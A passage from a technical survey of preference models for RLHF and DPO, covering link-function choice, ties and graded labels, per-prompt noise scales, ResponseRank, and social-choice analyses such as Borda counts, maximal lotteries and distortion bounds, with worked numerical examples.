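| Linear | 50.0% | 52.0% |

(Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher logistic prediction, but their formula gives 99.5%.) Under the logistic curve, a difference of two percentage points in one rate becomes 49 points in another. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric, increasing curve that reaches 0 and 1 only at infinity, which includes the normal curve. The linear curve is not in this class, and under it a change in one rate moves the prediction by at most the same amount.

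Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept some instability or weaken the strongest preferences. They also suggest that training on rankings of three or more items would help, since a ranking's probability is less sensitive than a pair's. This suggestion seems weak because the probability of any one ranking is usually small, which limits how much it can change, and because Plackett-Luce still predicts pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

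Xu and Kankanhalli tested the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of comparisons, and the second beat the third at a rate that varied from 0% to 100% between datasets. No dataset compared the first animal with the third. They then asked each trained model 200 times which of two animals it preferred. Fairly small changes in the data shifted the answers from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. Some of these shifts occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suggest could be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore shows that the trained models were sensitive to small changes in the data, but not that the logistic curve was the cause.

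### Training with the wrong curve

A more direct test is to generate preferences from one curve and train with another. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, did this with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Simulated annotators compared pairs of movements using either a logistic or a linear curve. Three of the algorithms assumed a logistic curve in both cases:

- online DPO;
- RM+PPO, which learns a reward model and then applies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm;
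- ZPG, which makes a small random change to the policy, compares the old and new versions, and uses the inverse of the logistic curve to estimate how much better one is.

Zhang and Ying's own method, Sign-SZPO, also makes random changes, but it uses the comparison only to decide whether to move towards the change or away from it, which requires no curve. The remaining method, evolution strategies, keeps whichever version the annotator prefers and also needs no curve. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50 random seeds.

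| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| RM+PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when preferences followed a linear curve, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Online DPO also did clearly worse on HalfCheetah. Zhang and Ying explain that under the wrong curve ZPG moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount, as if its learning rate kept changing.

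Zhang and Ying say that most of the baselines dropped significantly, but Online DPO on Hopper and RM+PPO on both robots changed by less than their margins of error. Evolution strategies assumes no curve and still lost 415 points on Hopper, so the linear annotator may simply have been harder to learn from on that robot. The HalfCheetah results are better evidence that a mismatch does harm.

Even a method that uses only the direction of a preference depends somewhat on the curve. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 1, while another earns 10 in 40% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 4 against 1, but if annotators nearly always choose the better of two attempts, the first wins about 60% of the comparisons. Zhang and Ying address this in their convergence guarantee by having the annotator compare batches of attempts by their average return. In their experiments,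 each comparison used a single attempt from each policy, which they say was enough because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically.

### Learning the curve from the data

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, by Nathan Kallus of Netflix and Cornell University, learns the shape of the curve along with the policy instead of choosing a curve in advance. The method assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another rises with the reward gap.

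This is possible because score gaps add up. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each curve predicts a different rate for A beating C, so comparing A with C helps identify the curve. Kallus shows that with at least three possible responses and enough variety in the comparisons, the data determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one overall scale.

The remaining uncertainty about the reward scale does not matter if the developer fixes a KL budget (a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model) instead of β. Doubling every reward then doubles the β that meets the budget, so the policy stays the same.

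Kallus develops three versions of the method. PSPO alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the current policy's gaps and improving the policy under that curve. OSPO estimates the win rate at each gap from other comparisons with similar gaps, and does so in a way that small errors in the estimated curve have little effect on the policy. RSPO trains on pairs of comparisons, so it learns from differences in the size of gaps as well as their direction. In practice RSPO still uses a logistic loss, so it is only partly protected when the true curve is not logistic.

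In simulations with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus started from a logistic curve and gradually split it into two steps. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As it changed, DPO got worse and PSPO stayed roughly level, while OSPO did best throughout. The most extreme curve was far from logistic, with a score gap of 1 giving a win rate of 56% and a gap of 2 giving 94%. The simulation isn't evidence that people choose this way.

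In a second experiment, Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons of its own responses to 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and Kallus again varied the curve that turned them into preferences. DPO got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic, and the new methods were less affected. RSPO was the most stable of them, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. The new methods assume that one curve applies to every comparison, which is false if annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others.

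### Picking a response or training a policy

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used the scores in different ways. Sun and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 500 responses to each prompt. This best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, so changing the scores makes no difference if their order stays the same.

A KL-regularised policy also depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose one reward model scores A above B by 2 and another by 4. Best-of-n picks A over B either way. But with β at 1, KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4, under the first model and by e⁴, or about 54.6, under the second.

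Raising β would undo a uniform doubling like this, but changing the curve stretches some gaps more than others, which no single β can undo. In the next table, β differs between the curves so that a 60% preference always multiplies the odds by 1.5. The other rows show the multipliers for stronger preferences.

| Win rate of A over B | Logistic | Normal | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
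| 90% | 9 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 41 | 7.3 |

The choice between the logistic and normal curves hardly matters for a developer whose annotators are often divided. It matters much more if many preferences are nearly unanimous, as they might be when one response is dangerous or plainly wrong.

The choice of curve can change which response best-of-n picks when some comparisons are missing, because the order of the scores can then depend on the curve. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, D beats C 90% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The logistic curve puts A 4.60 above C and B 4.39 above C, so best-of-n picks A. The normal curve puts A 2.33 above C and B 2.56 above C, so best-of-n picks B. Sun and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this problem because all their simulated labels followed the logistic curve. Comparing A with B directly would show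 which one people prefer without any assumption about the curve.

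## How do models handle ties, strength of preference and unequal noise?

A 60% win rate can mean that annotators judged a small difference carefully or a large difference carelessly. Bradley-Terry treats both cases alike, because it assumes the same amount of noise on every prompt. The heteroskedastic Bradley-Terry model lets the noise vary:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [r(A) − r(B)] / q ),

where q is the noise scale for the prompt. A reward gap of 0.41 with q at 1 gives A a 60% chance of winning, and so does a gap of 1.62 with q at 4. Collecting more binary labels doesn't help, because both settings predict the same labels. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general rule: multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same factor leaves every preference probability unchanged. Binary labels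 therefore identify only the ratio of gap to noise.

An ordinary reward model sets q to 1 everywhere, so it learns a gap of 0.41 in both cases. Best-of-n still picks the same response if the noise is the same for all responses to a prompt. But for a KL-regularised policy, quadrupling the noise on a prompt has the same effect as quadrupling β for that prompt.

To separate the utility gap between two items from noise in the comparison, a learner needs information beyond which item won, such as a tie, a stated strength of preference, a response time or a rating.

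### What a tie adds

Bradley-Terry gives ties a probability of zero. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it by assuming that a judge reports a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold α. A then wins with probability

P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α).

B's probability has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes this as the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by α. Davidson's 1970 model instead treats a tie as a third option, with a worth proportional to the geometric mean of the other two options' worths. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that in both models, ties become more likely as the score gap shrinks.

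Suppose A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1, and set each model so that equally good responses tie a third of the time:

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| Tie | 25.7% | 30.2% |
| B wins | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| Fitted worth ratio if ties are discarded | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Fitted worth ratio if ties are split evenly | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, so in his model the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equals the ratio of their worths. A developer can therefore discard the ties and still recover the right gap between A and B, though with less data. Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the gap. Picking a winner at random for each tie understates the gap under both models. Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, as some chatbot rankings do, has the same effect on average.

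The treatment of ties matters most when ties are common. Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and 90 report a tie, 8 prefer A and 2 prefer B. Discarding the ties gives a score gap of 1.39, splitting them equally between A and B gives 0.12, and the Rao-Kupper model gives 0.72.

When each pair has only one label, discarding a tie also lets the network give two equally good answers very different scores. Picking a winner by coin flip is worse, because it pushes the scores apart in a random direction. The Rao-Kupper loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so it pulls them together.

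Discarding ties is still common. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) dropped them from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language model answers, where they made up 26% of annotations. Khorasani and colleagues dropped ties from two NVIDIA preference datasets, where they made up 22% of the training records in HelpSteer2 and 6% in HelpSteer3. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) fits a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, but its experiments had no human-labelled ties to learn from, which these three datasets could supply.

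### Graded labels and margins

Some annotators also say whether the winner is slightly or much better. An ordinal model handles these labels by setting more thresholds on the perceived difference. The table shows the two earlier annotators, who both prefer A 60% of the time, assuming that each reports a tie when the perceived difference is below 0.69 and calls one response "much better" when it is above 2.

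| | Careful: gap 0.41, noise 1 | Careless: gap 1.62, noise 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preferred when ties aren't allowed | 60% | 60% |
| Tie | 32% | 8% |
| "Much better", for either response | 25% | 76% |

The careless annotator's impressions vary so widely that few are near zero and many are extreme in both directions. Ties and strong verdicts therefore distinguish two cases that binary labels can't, but only if both annotators use the same thresholds. If the careless annotator's thresholds are also four times as wide, the two columns become identical. Khorasani and colleagues make the same point about thresholds that vary freely from prompt to prompt.

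Developers more often use strength labels to set a margin m in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin loss gives stronger preferences larger margins. If the chosen response already leads by 2, the slope of the loss is 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, so training keeps widening the gap. The loss uses the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, with the margin as the threshold, but leaves out the probability of a tie, so the fitted scores no longer reproduce the observed win rates. If nine of ten annotators choose A and every label has a margin of 1, the fitted gap is 3.10 instead of 2.20.

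Margins alone have brought modest gains. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models for role-play dialogue by their average score on four accuracy measures. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry model raised this average from 63.5 to 64.2 with role-play data alone, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations.

A margin can also come from the model itself. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a role-play reward model that can still generate text, and set the margin by how much more likely the chosen reply is than the rejected one under that model. They report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry in ranking preferences, but their method also adds training data selected by the reward model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone. Likelihood is also a doubtful measure of strength of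 preference. As written, the formula sums over the words of each reply, so a long rejected reply gets a large margin even if it is nearly as good as the chosen one.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

A margin requires someone to decide how many units of reward "much better" is worth. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, needs only an order. It applies Plackett-Luce to comparisons instead of responses, in four steps:

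1. Sort the comparisons into local groups within which a strength signal means roughly the same thing, for example all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group by the signal. If the signal is response time, the fastest choice comes first, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is strong.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
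4. Give each comparison a score equal to the reward of its winner minus the reward of its loser, and minimise the Plackett-Luce loss of the ranking.

Ranking every comparison above the anchor trains the model to give each winner a higher reward than its loser. If a group has only one comparison, the probability that it ranks above the anchor is exp(gap)/(exp(gap) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't.

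With two comparisons and the anchor, the first training step is the same as for a ranking of three responses. Starting from equal rewards, it raises the reward gap in proportion to 2/3 for the stronger comparison and 1/6 for the weaker one. Bradley-Terry would raise both gaps in proportion to 1/2.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators with different working speeds. They ran 100 trials, training each reward model on 50 comparisons in five groups. In the drift-diffusion simulation, the annotator accumulates noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, which determines both the choice and the time it takes. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons.

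| Simulated annotators | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without local groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise in choices or times | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Independent noise in choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final results with 61% to 83% of the data. Without local groups, it did worse than Bradley-Terry because it wrongly treated fast annotators as having strong preferences.

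They then used MultiPref to train reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
| --- | --- |
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Annotator's stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

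Response time was no better than a random order, even though the researchers grouped comparisons by both annotator and text length. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justify their choices, and the recorded time covers all of this work. An obvious choice between two long answers can therefore take longer than a difficult one between two short answers. Even in a simpler task, an annotator may answer quickly because the difference is large or because they aren't paying attention. Grouping by annotator corrects for a consistent habit of hurrying, but not for changes in one person's pace, such as hurrying at the end of the day.

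Using stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength and contributed only a Bradley-Terry term.

Annotator agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, the method matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed judgements from four people, while the Bradley-Terry model learned from one. Agreement can also mislead when the training label comes from a lone dissenter, because the method may then rank the comparison as a strong preference in the wrong direction. Low agreement may reflect differences in taste instead of a small gap in quality.

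### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues combine margins with the heteroskedastic model in DPO. Their annotators grade each preference from 1 to 3, and the margin is proportional to the grade. The noise scale q can then enter the loss in two ways:

- (gap / q) − margin
- (gap − margin) / q

With a margin of 1 and q = 2, the first version sets a target gap of 2 because it measures the margin in units of noise. The second keeps the target gap at 1, but a shortfall affects the loss less.

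In the second version, known margins can sometimes identify q. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. The reward gaps for the first two comparisons add up to the gap for the third, so if we add the values of (gap − margin)/q for the first two and subtract the value for the third, the rewards cancel and leave 1/q. If the third margin were 2, the margins would cancel too, and q could be anything. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the margins identify q if and only if no set of response scores has gaps equal to all of them.

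Only 12 of 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none of 6,765 in HelpSteer2 meet this condition, since most prompts have only one pair of responses. Even for those 12, the proof assumes that the learner knows (gap − margin)/q for each comparison, which labels don't provide.

The researchers therefore estimate q from features of the prompt. They divide the prompts into five parts and train five pilot policies, each on four of the parts. They use each pilot to compute reward gaps for the prompts it didn't train on. A small network learns a scale between 1/2 and 2 for each prompt. The scale tends to be larger where the pilots' gaps are smaller than the margins. The researchers then freeze this network and train the final policy.

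The fitted scale reflects more than annotators' noise. A pilot can do poorly because the annotators were careless, the prompt is hard, or the pilot itself is poor. Response length can also distort the scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margins and average response length, and show that the one with more variable lengths gets a larger scale. Dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens removes the difference in that example, so their main method does this.

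They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and had a separate reward model compare each policy's answers with those of ordinary DPO:

| Training method | Win rate on 400 prompts | Win rate on 800 other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

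The learned scale added about one point without length normalisation and six to nine points with it. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers from 17.8% to 21.6%. All these policies came from a single training seed, and the full method also required training five pilots. The learned scale seems useful, but the experiments don't show that it works by correcting for noise.

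Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strength labels are informative. They took HelpSteer3 comparisons with at least three judgements, held out one judgement from each, and kept the cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength rating was low and 100% of the time when it was high. Stronger preferences are therefore more reproducible, but either a large reward gap or a low noise scale would produce this pattern.

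### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces a response's single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and response, and its next-token probabilities for the nine digits are rescaled to add up to one. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training maximises the chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one, and the reward is the average rating under the response's distribution.

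If A is equally likely to be rated 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to be rated 6 or 7, A's rating is higher 75% of the time and the two are equal 25% of the time. The model therefore assigns a probability to ties, but the loss counts equal ratings as a failure to prefer A.

Preference labels don't determine the width of the distribution, which the paper presents as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Suppose B always gets a 4, while A gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 3 otherwise. A wins 60% of the time, and its average rating is 0.2 higher. If B instead always gets a 5, while A gets a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise, A still wins 60% of the time, but the spread of its ratings and its average lead are both four times as large.

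Labels of absolute quality can narrow this down. In a second method, region flooding tuning, annotators mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training shifts probability towards ratings of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. The loss still favours a higher rating for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response, so the two continue to separate within those ranges. The method can also learn from pairs without quality labels.

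On a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the ordinal loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than the Bradley-Terry loss across the benchmarks. On the role-play test, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, it barely beat Bradley-Terry with a margin:

| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
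| Ordinal model | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Most of the improvement over the margin method therefore came from the quality labels. They also cut the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error (the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy) from 10.6% to 5.2%.

The benefit depended on who supplied the labels. The role-play data had detailed manual labels, while the general data had coarse labels that an AI system assigned and people made simple corrections to. With the coarse labels, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong, but its average over all four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9. The researchers suspect that the coarse labels were accurate enough for questions with a verifiable answer but too noisy for the rest.

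## What does a single score learn when people disagree?

Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things, and judging more carefully doesn't change that. Suppose half of a population follows Bradley-Terry with worths of 9, 3 and 1 for responses A, B and C. This half picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 90%. The other half finds all three equally good and splits evenly on every pair. In the pooled labels, A beats B 62.5% of the time, B beats C 62.5% and A beats C 70%.

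Each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry, but the pooled data do not. A rate of 62.5% for both A over B and B over C means odds of 5 to 3 for each, so under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over C should be 25 to 9, a rate of 73.5%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a general test. If a single set of scores explains the data, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.17, so no single set of scores fits. Pooled data pass the test if everyone has the same score gaps, and otherwise only by coincidence.

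### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Training produces scores even when none fit. To see which ones, let n(y, z) be the share of comparisons that are between y and z, and P(y beats z) the pooled win rate. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score of y is

Σ n(y, z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)], summed over the other responses z.

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, so

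Σ n(y, z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ n(y, z) · P(y beats z).

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts y will win, and the right side is the share y actually won. The fit matches each response's total wins, not its record against any particular opponent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to Zermelo. The early authors assumed the data came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the derivation doesn't need that assumption.

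The identity links reward models to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. With pairwise data, a response's Borda score is its average win rate against a randomly drawn opponent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that in RLHF the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues credit an earlier form of this result to Anderson and others.

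The proof takes one more step. Suppose every response faces the same mix of opponents. A response with score t then has a predicted average win rate of

f(t) = average of σ(t − r(z)) over opponents z.

This function is the same for every response and always rises with t. Since the predicted average equals the observed one, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

This result requires that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, that each response has its own free score, that the win rates are those of the whole population, and that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It also covers only the order of the responses. Unlike IPO's rewards, the fitted scores are not the average win rates, because Bradley-Terry stretches the win rates in a way that depends on the opponents.

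### The majority's favourite comes second

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite and beats each other colour by three votes to two. But across all five rankings, red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, because nobody ranks red last.

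If developers compare every pair equally often, the fitted worths of red, blue and green are about 4.69, 3.46 and 1:

| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |

All three rates are wrong by almost 18 percentage points, but each colour's rates add up to the right total. Red's two rates, for example, sum to 140% in both columns. With equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularised policy produces red 1.36 times as often as blue when β is 1, and about 21 times as often when β is 0.1.

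The order depends on how often each pair appears. If developers compare red with blue four times as often as the other pairs, blue's worth becomes 1.2 times red's. The colours are then no longer compared against the same mix of alternatives, so the Borda result doesn't apply.

Whether red is a bad answer is a matter of judgement. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, but also report the old complaint that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, a widely acceptable response may be what the developer wants. The stronger objection is that the developer never chose this rule, which came with the loss function.

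### Two meanings of independence

Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding green gives red the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as defined in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Under that definition, the group's order of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two.

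Luce's axiom, by contrast, is about people's own choices. These five people satisfy it for red and blue because two choose red and three choose blue whether or not green is available. The change comes entirely from the method that combines their comparisons. The Bradley-Terry scores violate social-choice IIA even though the probabilities calculated from them always satisfy Luce's axiom.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from the simulated population, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on its scores. When the only options were red and blue, the policy almost never answered red. When the researchers added green, it answered red almost every time.

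They trained a second policy to approximate a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. This policy answered blue almost every time in both cases.

The experiment confirms that the reversal persists through full training. But the fitted gap between red and blue is only 0.30, so the policy's near-certainty comes from strong optimisation. A larger KL penalty would have left it more evenly divided. One-word answers also allow every pair to be compared many times, which doesn't happen with ordinary text.

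### Losing a unanimous vote

When Bradley-Terry gives each response a separate score that can vary freely, a response A that everyone prefers to B gets the higher fitted score, because it has the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and others (2024) showing that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

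Suppose each response has some level of accuracy and formality. All annotators value accuracy, but 90% like formality and 10% dislike it. Each annotator weights the two attributes in their own way and always chooses the response with the higher weighted total. Every pair of responses appears equally often.

| Response | Accuracy | Formality | Utility for the 90% | Utility for the 10% | Fitted score |
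| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.32 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2.98 |

Every annotator prefers A to B, but the fitted reward ranks B higher. It has a weight of 1.32 on formality and −0.98 on accuracy, although every annotator values accuracy. D is three times as formal as C, but C and D each beat B 90% of the time. A formality weight large enough to match C's win rate would make D's score too high. The negative weight on accuracy offsets this because D is the most accurate. A and B differ so little in accuracy that their unanimous comparison hardly affects the loss.

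Halpern and colleagues note that the linear case is a simplification because many reward models also train the features. According to their survey, Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failure also occurs in richer classes of reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* reports that the pair also found a reweighting of the loss that restores unanimity. None of this shows how often reward models reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

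### A defence based on single labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the cost of labels to explain why RLHF works so well even though Bradley-Terry breaks so many rules of good voting. Developers usually pay one person to judge each pair, so every observed win rate is 0% or 100%. If every pair of responses to a prompt has one label, a response's Borda score is the number of opponents it beat. Xiao and colleagues prove that any response that beat all the others then ranks first, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

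The theorem applies to the labels, though, and these may not match the population's preferences. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair of colours. Red beats both of its rivals in 40% of such datasets, and blue, the population's majority favourite, does so in only 36%. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. A reward model also shares its weights across prompts, so single labels on many similar prompts may act like many labels on one prompt and restore the Borda order.

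Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour here largely incidental. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. If the scores are free and every annotator gives a complete ranking, this guarantees that a response everyone prefers to another ranks above it and that a majority's favourite comes first. Blue therefore wins in the colour example. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce their labels to the majority's choice.

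### How much average utility can be lost?

Majority votes and Borda scores both leave out how much people care. Suppose everyone follows Bradley-Terry, but 40% of people prefer A by a utility gap of 4 and 60% prefer B by a gap of 2. A's average utility is 0.4 higher than B's, but A wins only 46% of comparisons, so its fitted score is 0.14 below B's. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so the people who care most have less influence on the fitted score than on average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that unless the link function is linear, win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even when there are only two responses.

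Distortion measures how bad the result might be. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case among all populations that would produce the same win rates. A distortion of 3 means average utility might have been three times as high under another policy.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) derived bounds for annotators who follow Bradley-Terry with different utilities, as Halpern and colleagues report. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(η · gap), so a larger η means more consistent choices. As η grows, the leading terms are:

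- With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion below η/2.
- A maximal lottery achieves η/2.
- RLHF without a KL penalty, which always picks the Borda winner, has a worst case of at least η and at most a constant times η².

RLHF's worst case is therefore at least twice as bad as the best possible worst case. Distortion rises with η because consistent choices show the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. An annotator who picks their ideal response over their least favourite 99% of the time has an η of only 4.6, so bounds for very large η may not be informative about such people. These bounds also describe the worst-case population, not a typical one.

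### Does a richer representation make it worse?

A reward model can give two responses different scores only if its internal representation distinguishes them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* measures how far a reward model's loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every pooled win rate exactly, and splits this excess into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single set of scores can fit. A finer representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more disagreements.

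The colours can illustrate this. A representation that can't distinguish red from blue must give them one score. Together they beat green 80% of the time, which a single gap fits exactly. The table gives the excess loss per comparison:

| Representation and scores | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue merged | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| All separate, Bradley-Terry fit | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
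| All separate, gaps limited as in the paper's bound | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

In the paper's experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. This needs explaining because a finer representation can always match a coarser one by giving responses the same score, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, its best total can't be higher.

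The paper's lower bound covers only rewards whose predictions are no more decisive than the win rates that the representation preserves. Blue beats green 60% of the time, so the model may predict at most 60%. The paper calls this condition mild, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit violates it by predicting 78%. In this example, the finer representation is worse only when the scores must meet this condition. The intermediate optimum in the experiments therefore probably reflects how the scores were fitted, and isn't a reason to prefer a coarser reward model.

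### Separate scores for separate groups

Instead of looking for the best compromise, a developer can fit several sets of scores. A mixture of k Plackett-Luce models assumes that the population has k groups, each with its own worths. If group c makes up a share α(c) of the population and gives a ranking the probability P_c, then

P(ranking) = α(1) · P₁(ranking) + … + α(k) · P_k(ranking).

Nobody knows which group produced each ranking, so the usual way to fit the mixture is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first takes the current scores and shares and calculates the probability that each ranking came from each group:

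γ(c) = α(c) · P_c(ranking) / P(ranking).

The second step sets each group's share to its average γ over all rankings, and refits the group's scores with each ranking's Plackett-Luce loss weighted by γ(c). Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the worths of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 in the first group and 1, 2 and 3 in the second. The ranking ABC has probability 1/3 in the first group and 1/15 in the second, so the probability that it came from the first group is 83%. If the annotator had said only that A beats B, the probability would be 64%.

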